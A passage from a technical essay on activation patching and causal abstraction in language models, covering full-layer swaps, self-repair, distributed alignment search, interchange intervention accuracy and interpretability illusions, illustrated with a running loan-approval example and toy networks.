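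Vig and colleagues then left "nurse" in the text and replaced numbers in the activations at that word with the ones the model computes for "man". Replacing them one at a time and adding up the effects gave a much smaller total than replacing them all together. The sum was 4.0 and the joint effect 112.3 in the second-smallest model, and 2.9 and 225.2 in the largest. They conclude that the numbers act in synergy. Part of the gap could come from measuring in ratios, because effects that add up in log odds multiply in a ratio. For example, the effects of ten changes of 0.5 each in log odds would sum to about 6.5 on the proportional measure if the changes were made separately, but come to about 147 if they were made together. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results hold under other measures.

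By contrast, the separate effects of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention part, summed to within about 11 percent of their joint effect, and their direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total. In the 12-layer model, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Whether an investigator can add up the effects of separate patches therefore depends on the components and on the measure.

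### Why replacing a whole layer repeats the text edit

To avoid missing a copy of the premise, an investigator could patch every position of a layer at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for two prompts of equal length, this gives exactly the output of the source prompt. The argument for layer 10 goes as follows.

1. Because the prompts have the same number of tokens, every position in the base run has a counterpart in the source run. The patch makes all the activations after layer 10 equal to those of the source run.
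2. The model computes layer 11 from these activations, its weights, the position numbers and the rule about which positions attention may draw on. The weights, position numbers and rule are the same in both runs, so the activations after layer 11 also equal those of the source run.
3. The same reasoning applies to layer 12 and to every layer after it.
4. The model therefore gives "Yes" a score of 3.5 and "No" a score of 2.0, as it does for the "early" prompt. The log odds are +1.5, and the effect of the patch is 2.5, exactly the total effect.

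This is true at any layer and for any pair of prompts of equal length, whatever the model has learned. If "early" were two tokens, the positions would no longer line up and the argument would fail at step 1. Vig and colleagues had already noted a version of the identity, in which replacing all the numbers they were studying gives the total effect by definition.

A full-layer swap therefore isolates the premise no better than the text edit that produced the source prompt. If the word "early" adds 0.4 to the log odds regardless of what it describes, the swap carries over that 0.4. If the source prompt comes from a bank's files and also lists a higher income, the swap carries over the income. The swap also doesn't show where the model uses the premise, because the result is the same at every layer. It is a good test of an investigator's software, because any output that differs from the source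 prompt's by more than rounding error means the code is wrong.

The identity also holds for a single activation, the one after the last layer at the final position. The model computes its scores from that vector alone, so replacing it gives the source output, even if the prompts differ in length. The patch therefore replaces the model's answer, even though it changes only one vector. For example, a source prompt that says "late" and gives an income of 120,000 has log odds of +2.2. Copying its last activation into the run with an income of 40,000 moves the log odds from −1.0 to +2.2, although the applicant repaid late in both prompts.

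States earlier in the prompt may also hold a conclusion. Wong and colleagues trained classifiers that could predict the model's choice in multiple-choice questions from its activations just after the last option, before the place for the answer. However, the information may not affect the answer from there, because swapping the part of the activation that the classifier used had a negligible effect at that point and a large effect only at the last token before the answer. An investigator who patches late in the prompt should therefore check whether a source prompt with the same premise but a different answer has the same effect.

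### Words generated after the first

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure every effect on the next token, and the identity holds only for that token. Suppose patching all of layer 10 makes the model answer "Yes". To choose the token after "Yes", the model adds "Yes" at a new position and computes that position's activations from the first layer up. In each layer, attention uses activations from the layer below at the earlier positions. From layer 11 onward, these activations come from the "early" prompt. In layers 1 to 10, they still come from the "late" prompt, because the patch changed nothing below layer 10.

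The first token doesn't have this problem because the patch overwrites whatever the lower layers computed. For the second token, the activation at the new position already contains information from the "late" prompt by layer 10, and nothing overwrites it. The model could answer "Yes" and then write that the applicant repaid late. If it reasons in writing before it answers, the identity holds only for the first token of the reasoning, and the answer may come hundreds of tokens later.

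An investigator can extend the identity to later tokens by also patching each new position. This requires running the source prompt with the same generated tokens appended and copying the layer 10 activation at each new position. Every next token then matches what the model would predict from the source prompt and those tokens. The investigator could instead replace the activations at all layers, starting with the vectors the model looks up for each token, but that amounts to changing the text.

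### Partial swaps and mixed states

A whole-state patch can be more selective than the text edit only if it leaves some positions in the layer unpatched, and those positions may still carry the old premise. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In the source prompt, "vile" and "hated" replace "sweet" and "cherished". The log odds compare "terrible" with "great". Patching the position of either word alone at layer 2 moves the log odds about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still expresses the old opinion.

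The result also depends on the layer. At layer 10, patching the verb's position moves the log odds by only 0.09 of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements show the sentiment moving across the layers from the two words to the last word of the prompt. In the loan prompt, only position 7 differs before the first layer, so replacing its vector at that point is the same as changing the word. Each later layer can copy information about the repayment to other positions, and a patch at position 7 doesn't change copies made in earlier layers. A small effect at layer 10 could therefore mean that the premise hardly matters or that the model has already copied it elsewhere.

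Patching more positions would catch more of these copies, but it would also bring over more of the other differences between the prompts. Patching every position is the same as swapping the full layer. Even a patch on position 7 alone carries over any positive associations of the word "early" along with the information about the repayment. Choosing positions separates the premise from the unwanted differences only if the model stores them at different positions.

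A partial swap also leaves the model with some activations from one prompt and the rest from another. After the patch at layer 10, position 7 holds the activation for "early", while the activations at "40,000" and at the question come from a run on the prompt with "late". Probably no prompt would produce this combination, since "early" at position 7 would normally change the later activations as well. The movie review with "vile" and "cherished" is also odd, but it is a prompt someone could write.

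Mixed states can move the answer further than the source prompt does. Using a similar set of movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched both the adjective and verb positions in Pythia-410m, another small language model. At layers 14 and 15, the patch moved the log odds by 120.3 and 121.7 percent of the total effect. The lower ends of the uncertainty intervals were at least 104 percent, so the excess is real. It may not be common, though, because whole-state patching exceeded 100 percent in only one of the seven models they tested this way.

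An excess like this could arise if other positions partly counteract the effect of the words in the source run. Suppose that in the loan model the state at "early" raises the log odds by 3.0, and the states at later positions lower them by 0.5 in response, for a total effect of 2.5. A patch on position 7 alone omits the later states, so it moves the log odds by 3.0, or 120 percent of the total effect. The premise's effect in ordinary use is still the 2.5 measured by the text edit, because the counteracting states are then present too.

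An experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests that a mixed state can also weaken a patch. They used questions with four lettered options, such as one that describes an object as white and asks for its colour. In a second version, they swapped the text of the correct option with that of another, so that "white" might move from (A) to (B). They then copied activations at the line breaks after these options from the first version into the second, and measured how far this restored the original answer's score. The table shows the recovery when they replaced whole activations.

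| Where the copied activation went | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| After the option with the same content | 0.702 | 0.713 |
| After the option with the same letter | 0.178 | 0.910 |

Matching by letter puts the activation for "(A) white" after the text "(A) grey". Wong and colleagues suggest that in Llama the new activation conflicts with its context, and they note that replacing only one direction of the activation worked much better in that model (0.747). This is an interpretation, and the same kind of mismatch did no apparent harm in Qwen. A low recovery could mean that the activation doesn't carry the relevant information, or that the model can't use it in that context.

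### Self-repair

Later layers can also respond to an edit in ways that hide part of its effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how language models recall facts by ablating layers, which means removing their contribution. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token is currently the most likely. This self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training and can teach it to cope with missing parts.

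Suppose the patch on position 7 would raise the log odds by 2.0 if the later layers did only what they do in the base run. If those layers respond in a way that reduces the increase by 0.7, the investigator measures 1.3. Whether 1.3 is too low depends on why they respond. If they also make "Yes" less likely when the model processes the "early" prompt, the reduction is part of how the premise ordinarily affects the answer. If they respond because the new activation is inconsistent with the old ones around it, the reduction is a side effect of the patch. With a full-layer swap, only the first explanation is possible, because every later layer does exactly what it does for the source prompt.

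McGrath and colleagues' results do not show how much compensation an interchange intervention causes. Ablation removes a contribution that the rest of the network normally receives, whereas a patch replaces it with one that the model computes for another prompt. A patch may therefore disturb the network less, at least if the two prompts are similar. Later studies of this compensation include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

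An investigator can test for compensation by repeating the patch while holding later components at their base values. If the effect grows, those components were counteracting the patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz did something similar in six small models by fixing each later position's attention weights. Whole-state patches kept 90 percent of their summed effect, so on balance, changes in attention weights account for little of it. However, the MLP layers could still respond to the patch, and a summed effect can hide compensation at particular sites.

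## Finding the part of the state that carries the premise

A whole-state patch can't separate pieces of information that the model stores at the same position, such as the repayment and the income in the activation at the question. To replace only the part that carries the premise, the investigator has to divide the activation.

The simplest way to divide an activation is by its individual numbers, or neurons. This often fails, because one number can carry several pieces of information and one piece of information can affect many numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. From them it computes two intermediate numbers:

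h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and we want to change x₁ from 0 to 1 inside the network. Then x₁ and x₂ would both be 1, so the answer should be True. But replacing h₁ with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers False, because h₂, which we left unchanged, was computed partly from the old x₁.

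Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂, so the information about x₁ lies along a direction that involves both numbers. Moving the state along that direction changes only x₁, and the network answers True. In a language model, an investigator has to search for the direction among thousands of numbers.

### A causal model of the loan decision

The search needs a target, so the investigator first writes down what the premise is supposed to do. For the loan prompt, a small causal model might have two variables and one rule:

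- Repayment is early or late, as the prompt states.
- Income is 40,000 or 120,000, as the prompt states.
- The answer is Yes if the repayment is early or the income is 120,000, and No otherwise.

This rule gives the same answers as the language model in all four of the earlier invented cases. Many other procedures would too, so the match doesn't show that the language model keeps a separate record of the repayment and combines it with the income. Interventions are a harder test. In the causal model, we can give one application the repayment record of another and read off the answer. If the language model works the same way, replacing the matching part of its internal state with that part from the other application should give the same answer.

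Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the two always agree. For a base input *b* and a source input *s*, it requires that

network's answer on *b*, with its repayment part taken from *s* = rule(repayment in *s*, income in *b*)

The same must hold when the investigator swaps the income part or both parts. Geiger and colleagues' formal definition is stricter because it covers every value one could write into those parts of the network, including values that no prompt produces. Researchers usually test only interchange interventions, in which the new values come from real prompts.

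The table shows what the rule predicts when only the repayment changes.

| Base input | Source input | Answer on base | Answer on source | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early, 40,000 | late, 120,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| late, 40,000 | late, 120,000 | No | Yes | No |
| late, 40,000 | early, 120,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| late, 120,000 | early, 40,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the most informative. The model answers Yes to both prompts, but the swap should produce a No because it combines a late repayment with a low income. A patch that did nothing, or that also carried over the high income, would leave the answer at Yes. The last row is almost useless because nearly any patch would pass it.

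The relation always depends on an alignment, which specifies the part of the network that stands for each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under corresponding interventions without revealing where the network represents each variable. Several definitions of causal abstraction are in use, and researchers do not agree on which suits which situation, according to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026).

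### Replacing one direction of an activation

Once the investigator has chosen some directions, a subspace patch replaces the base activation with

h_new = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The columns of the matrix P are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying the difference between the two activations by Pᵀ measures that difference along each direction, and multiplying the result by P turns these measurements back into a change to the activation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula on a language model with 8 billion parameters, but it works the same way when each activation has only two numbers. Let the base activation be (1, 2), the source activation (3, 1) and the single direction (0.6, 0.8).

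1. The source minus the base is (2, −1).
2. Along the chosen direction, this difference measures 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4.
3. Multiplying the direction by 0.4 gives (0.24, 0.32).
4. Adding this to the base gives (1.24, 2.32).

Along the chosen direction, the base is 2.2 and the source is 2.6, and the patched activation is also 2.6. Along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), the base is 0.4 and the source is −1.8, and the patched activation is still 0.4. The patched activation therefore has the source's value along the chosen direction and the base's value along the other, even though both numbers in the vector changed and neither equals its source value. If P contained both directions, the formula would give (3, 1), the result of a whole-state patch.

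Geiger and colleagues class this as a soft intervention, because the rest of the activation still depends on the base input. If a loan file mentions a late fee and the model represents the fee along directions that aren't patched, that representation remains. Replacing the whole activation with one from a file without the fee might remove it. The patched state can still be inconsistent, as a prompt can be when a text edit changes the premise but leaves the fee in.

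The formula isolates the premise only if the chosen directions isolate it. If the direction for the repayment also encodes some information about the income, the patch changes both.

### How distributed alignment search finds the directions

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, is the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced for finding directions that fit a proposed causal model. It replaces a search through groups of neurons, which quickly becomes too large to complete, with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks. For the loan prompt it works like this:

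1. The investigator chooses a site and a number of directions, and starts with arbitrary ones.
2. The investigator draws a base input and a source input, and uses the causal model to work out what the answer should be if only the repayment changed. This answer is the training label.
3. The language model processes both inputs, and a subspace patch copies the current directions from the source run into the base run.
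4. The procedure computes how probable the label is after the patch, and adjusts the directions to make it more probable. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such rounds, the investigator tests the directions on pairs that played no part in training.

The labels come from the investigator's hypothesis, not from the language model's outputs. For the pair in the first row of the table, the language model answers Yes to both prompts, but DAS trains on the label No. DAS therefore looks for directions that make the model behave as the hypothesis predicts. Its objective rewards the predicted answer no matter how far the patch pushes the log odds, so it can also affect the measured size of an effect.

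The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = patched runs that give the predicted answer / all patched runs

Suppose we test a repayment patch on all 16 ordered pairs of the four loan prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. A patch that does nothing gets 12 of them right, an IIA of 75 percent. A patch that replaces the entire answer with the source's also gets 12 right. There is only one pair, the one in the first row of the table, that both patches get wrong. A score of 80 percent might therefore mean very little here, and an investigator should either report the scores of trivial patches or choose more pairs on which they fail.

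IIA also measures only whether the patched model gives the expected answer. In the prompt with a late repayment and an income of 40,000, the text edit raised the log odds from −1.0 to +1.5. A patch that raises them to +0.1 counts as a success, and so does one that raises them to +4.0. A patch can therefore have a much smaller or larger effect than the premise does and still get a perfect IIA.

### From toy networks to Alpaca

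Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should answer True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. Their causal model checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found directions with an IIA of 100 percent, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60 percent. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training data, so they are better evidence that suitable directions exist than of how well the method generalises.

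The second experiment reused the 2020 study's task, in which the sentences in each pair differ by one noun. That study had swapped whole activations and found groups of mutually consistent examples that each covered less than 4 percent of the data. With DAS, the researchers found directions in the ninth layer of a BERT model that scored 100 percent for the relation between the two nouns, so whole activations had been too coarse a unit, at least for this task.

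Geiger and colleagues then trained a second set of directions inside the first, to see whether the apparent record of the relation would split into a separate record of each noun. It did, with an IIA of 97 to 98 percent, so the network seemed to be storing the two words there rather than a conclusion about which was more general. In the network that compared objects, the same check scored about 51 percent, close to chance, so that network apparently did store whether two objects were the same.

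Directions that score perfectly for "repaid late" might carry the word "late" instead of the fact about the loan, in which case they don't isolate the premise. One test is to patch from prompts that express the fact differently, such as "after the due date". If the directions still work, they probably carry more than the word "late".

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to a much larger model in *Interpretability at Scale*. They developed Boundless DAS, which learns how many directions to use as well as where they point, and tested it on Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The model's task was to say whether a price lies between two bounds. They found directions that matched two yes-or-no variables, one for each bound, and the alignment held up when the inputs and instructions changed. Alpaca is old by current standards, but the work showed that DAS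 was practical on a language model not trained specially for the task.

### Measuring whether the rest stays the same

An ordinary IIA score does not distinguish a patch that fails to change the premise from one that changes something else. Huang and colleagues (2024) built RAVEL, a dataset of questions about entities and their attributes, to score these two failures separately. A city, for example, has a country, a continent and a language. If an investigator patches the continent from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, the model should now output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as its language. One score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the other is the share in which the remaining attributes stay the same.

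A whole-state patch that made the model treat Paris as Tokyo would do perfectly on the first score and fail the second, while a patch that did nothing would do the opposite. Among the standard tests of internal edits, this pair of scores comes closest to measuring isolation. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of DAS on both requirements at once, and it did best among the methods they compared on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

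Isolation allows other things to change as a consequence of the premise, but RAVEL's second score does not. If a patch makes a model treat Paris as a Japanese city, the model may infer that people there speak Japanese, and RAVEL would count this as a failure even if the patch had changed only the country. The score also covers only the attributes in the dataset, so a patch could alter the model's estimate of the city's size or climate without lowering the score. And RAVEL's questions ask for facts about a city, whereas a decision involves weighing several premises against each other.

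The same idea could still help with the loan prompt. After patching the repayment, an investigator could replace the question about approval with "When did she repay her last loan?" or "How much does she earn?" Since attention draws only on earlier positions, the activations before the question do not depend on which question follows. The investigator can therefore ask many questions after one patch at "late", and only the answers that concern the repayment or follow from it should change.

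The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes RAVEL. Participants submit a location in a model and a way of dividing the activation there into parts. The benchmark then intervenes on one part and checks whether the answer changes as a causal model predicts (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The other tasks cover arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, school science and naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The four models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, DAS was the strongest method for locating the causal model's variables.

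The 2025 shared task was an open competition on this benchmark. Only one team entered the causal-variable part, with two methods, and Arad and colleagues report significant gains from low-dimensional and non-linear ways of dividing the activation. Results from one team are weak evidence about which method is best in general. The non-linear gains also need careful interpretation, because a more flexible method can find more of what is in the model but can also fit a hypothesis that the model does not follow.

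### Adding months and choosing pronouns

Feucht and colleagues applied DAS to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" in Llama-3.1-8B. Their causal model has three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. Patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October. At the last word of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, such patches had an IIA above 95 percent. Immediately after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the IIA for the resulting month reached 100 percent. The researchers infer that the model combines the two inputs at this point. For the months, they needed only 8 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

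They then used the directions in a way DAS had not trained them for, patching the sum from an arithmetic prompt, "6+8=", into questions about months. If the model handles both tasks by ordinary addition, it should turn 14 into February, the second month of the next year. It did so about as often as it answers month questions correctly without a patch. When they patched from a month question into an addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, sometimes with an extra 100, in over 60 percent of cases and never answered with a month. Because the researchers had trained the directions for each task separately, this agreement is better evidence than the original IIA.

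The experiment also showed that the model had computed the correct sum in 63 percent of the cases where it gave a wrong month. Patching the model's state into an addition prompt revealed this, which a text edit could hardly have done. In these cases, the model apparently went wrong in converting the sum to a month.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies a choice closer to a decision with competing reasons. The prompts introduce a technician who goes by "they", mention a customer who goes by "she", and then leave a gap for the technician's pronoun. A model might reuse the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent one or fall back on the stereotype that technicians are men. Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS to train separate directions for each mechanism. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the IIA at the best layers was 100 percent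 for each of the first two mechanisms and 90 percent for the stereotype.

All three sets of directions scored high. To check whether each set isolates one mechanism, the researchers froze the directions and tested every set on data designed to single out each mechanism. The table gives the IIAs for OLMo-2-13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Directions trained for | Data singling out the stated pronoun | Data singling out the stereotype | Data singling out the most recent pronoun |
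|---|---|---|---|
| Stated pronoun | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Stereotype | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Most recent pronoun | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The first two rows are nearly the same. Trinley and colleagues found this pattern in most of their models and conclude that the directions for the stated pronoun and for the stereotype behave as one overlapping subspace. An investigator who had trained only the stereotype directions would have seen a good score and no sign that the patch also carried the stated pronoun. For a loan decision, the same precaution would mean training directions for both repayment and income and testing each on cases where only the other should matter.

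### What a high score supports

A high IIA on new pairs supports the claim that, for prompts and swaps like those tested, replacing these directions makes the model answer as if only the repayment had changed. This claim rests largely on the investigator's choice of variables, their possible values, the rule that combines them and the site, and on the assumption that the repayment lies along straight directions. Another causal model might score just as well. In Geiger and colleagues' object task, a network with 32 neurons per layer scored 99 percent for a causal model that compares both pairs first, and the same for one that compares only the left pair before working out the rest in a single step.

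Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where each letter stands for a simple comparison. At one site, directions for the final answer had an IIA of about 78 percent. The researchers grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them worked, and found that the directions did well mainly where "A and B" was false. In those cases the answer is the value of C, so directions that carry only C can be mistaken for a slightly noisy record of the answer.

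If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, "A and B" is true in a quarter of cases. A patch that carries only C gives the wrong answer when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". This happens in 0.5 × 0.375, or about 19 percent, of pairs, so the patch would score about 81 percent, close to what Li and colleagues measured. In the loan example, the answer for applicants with low incomes depends only on the repayment, so a test with few high-income applicants could similarly make a record of the repayment look like a record of the decision.

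The score also depends on which pairs and swaps the investigator samples. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. Swapping a tenth of a model's variables at a time is a milder test than swapping half of them, so equal scores on the two tests support different claims. The estimate also has sampling error, for which the paper uses a conservative formula. At 95 percent confidence, 200 patched runs give a margin of nearly 10 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,600 runs. The formula holds only if the investigator fixes the number of runs beforehand and doesn't stop as soon as the score looks good.

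### Why the maps need limits

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. An investigator could instead apply any reversible function to the activation, swap some of the resulting numbers and apply the function in reverse. This would allow for premises that the model stores in a curved or otherwise complicated form, but it creates a serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the function, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

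1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

In a simplified version of the argument, a function converts each activation into two labels, each of which identifies the prompt that produced it. The second assumption makes this possible. The two labels match for an ordinary prompt, but swapping one label between two runs gives a mismatched pair. No ordinary prompt produces such a pair, so the function's designer is free to choose which activation it is converted back into. The designer can look up the answer that the algorithm predicts for the pair and choose an activation that leads to that answer,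 which exists by the third assumption. The patched network will then follow the algorithm every time, but only because the function was designed to produce that result. With a subspace patch, the designer can't choose an activation for each pair separately, because the choice of directions fixes the result for every pair.

A proof that such a function exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps and tested them on networks that could not do the task. On a task that compares two pairs of objects, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80 percent. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With a sufficiently complex map, they got near-perfect scores from models with random weights. The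 410-million-parameter version began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but its IIA was near-perfect throughout training. Because the score was the same whether or not the model had been trained, it can't be evidence that training produced the algorithm.

The scores of linear maps, by contrast, rose with the same language model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This is the main empirical argument for restricting the maps, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the restriction formally. They also found cases in which a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map too may have learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023, when DAS raised the IIA above chance in random networks whose hidden layers were far larger than the input, though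 not in small ones.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of permitted maps. One reason to permit linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information available in linear form. They knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols that way. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore seems reasonable for language models, but an investigator who does so is assuming how the model stores the premise rather than discovering it.

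The other safeguard is to test on cases that differ from the training cases in a way that matters. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did well on new prompts that reused names from the training prompts, but the IIA was low when the training and test prompts shared no names. The maps had apparently learned about particular names instead of a general rule. MIB's private test set for this task likewise contains only names and objects absent from the public data. Without such a test, the gains from non-linear methods in the 2025 competition would be hard to interpret.

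Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) use both safeguards in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They restrict DAS to a single direction, train it on one language and test it on others, across fifteen languages and four models. They also test whether the direction affects answers it should not change, by pairing phrases such as "the man" and "the men" with the unrelated continuations "dog" and "run". The effects carried over to other languages significantly more than to these controls. For the loan model, the new cases might include other kinds of loan and other ways of describing a late payment. The controls might be questions whose answers don't depend on the repayment.

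Even a linear map can pass a patching test for the wrong reasons. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link features that have no causal connection when the model runs normally, so that together they imitate the variable in the hypothesis. More flexible maps raise the risk, and in one of the paper's tests such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. New prompts may not expose this error, because a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the unpatched model doesn't use, and can do so as reliably on new prompts as on old ones.

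## When a patch opens a pathway the model does not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how a subspace patch can open a pathway that the unpatched model does not use, and calls this an interpretability illusion. Several developers of DAS replied that it is not an illusion. The two sides agree on most of the algebra but disagree about what evidence, beyond a changed answer, an investigator needs before saying that a direction carries a premise.

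### Two directions that do nothing by themselves

A patch along one direction changes the answer only if the base and source activations differ along that direction and a change along it can affect the output. A direction in which the model stores the premise meets both conditions. But a direction can also meet them if one part of it accounts for the difference between the activations and an unrelated part affects the output.

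Suppose that, at some point in the loan model, the activations for "late" and "early" differ along a direction that no later part of the model uses. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected, because changing the activation along it does not change the output. Suppose also that along a second direction, at right angles to the first, the activation is almost the same for every loan prompt, but a large enough change would raise the score for "Yes". They call this second direction dormant. Dormancy depends on which prompts the investigator compares, so a direction that is dormant for loan applications may be active when the model processes a recipe.

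Patching along either direction alone leaves the answer unchanged, but patching along the diagonal between them can change it. The base and source activations differ along the diagonal because they differ along its disconnected part. To match the source's value on the diagonal, the patch moves the base activation along all of it, including the dormant part. Information about the repayment, which had no effect along the disconnected direction, now moves the activation along the dormant direction, which affects later layers.

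Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with an activation of two numbers. The base activation is (0, 0), the source activation is (1, 0), and the output equals the second number. Patching the whole state gives (1, 0) and an output of 0, which is correct because the premise has no effect through this activation. The diagonal direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the two activations differ by 0.71 along it. Patching along the diagonal therefore adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), which gives (0.5, 0.5) and an output of 0.5. An investigator who tried only the diagonal would wrongly report that the premise has an effect through this activation.

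How large the effect can get depends on the mixture. If the activations differ by D along the disconnected direction, and the patched direction makes an angle α with it, the patch moves the activation along the dormant direction by

D × cos α × sin α

Makelov and colleagues prove that this is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals D/2. If these were the only two directions, a method that searches for a large effect would find an equal mix of both.

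### A network with three hidden numbers

Their toy network takes one number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden numbers, and adds these up with the weights (0, 2, 1):

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

The network copies its input, x, to its output. The first hidden number, h₁, varies with x but is causally disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input but would change the output if it were nonzero. The third, h₃, carries x to the output.

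Let the base input be 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1), and the source input 5, with hidden state (5, 0, 5). Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ works like this:

1. The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4).
2. The diagonal is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), and the difference along it is 4/√2.
3. Multiplying the diagonal by 4/√2 gives (2, 2, 0).
4. Adding this to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

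| Patched direction | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patches in the last two rows give the same output by different routes. After the patch on h₃, the output of 5 comes entirely from h₃. After the diagonal patch, h₃ still holds its old value of 1, and the other 4 comes from h₂, which contributes nothing on any ordinary input. The two outputs match for every pair of inputs, so no score based on the output can distinguish the patches. A whole-state patch also has the same effect here.

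An unusual hidden state is not enough to identify the bad patch. Every input gives a state of the form (x, 0, x), but neither the bad patch's (3, 2, 1) nor the other patch's (1, 0, 5) has that form. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods, including Boundless DAS, produce states outside a model's ordinary range. They argue that the harm depends on the claim being made. A deviation that does not change the result of later computation is harmless to claims about that result, but it can still mislead an investigator about the steps. In the toy network, both patched states differ from (5, 0, 5) only in ways that do not affect the output. Either patch therefore supports the claim that the output follows x, but the diagonal patch can mislead an investigator about which hidden numbers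 carry x.

### Name order in GPT-2 Small

The two directions are easy to find in a real transformer because of how its MLPs work. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP expands an activation of 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. That matrix must map at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, to zero. Any difference between prompts along those directions is causally disconnected.

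Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already traced how GPT-2 Small finds this answer. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal at the last word that indicates whether the repeated name, John, came first or second in the opening sentence. Heads in later layers use the signal to avoid that position and copy the other name. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8.

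For the source input, the researchers swapped the names in the opening sentence, which then begins "Then, John and Mary". This text edit should not change the answer, which is still Mary. Patching only the signal should change the answer to John. The model would process the base input with the signal that the repeated name came first, so it should avoid the first name, Mary.

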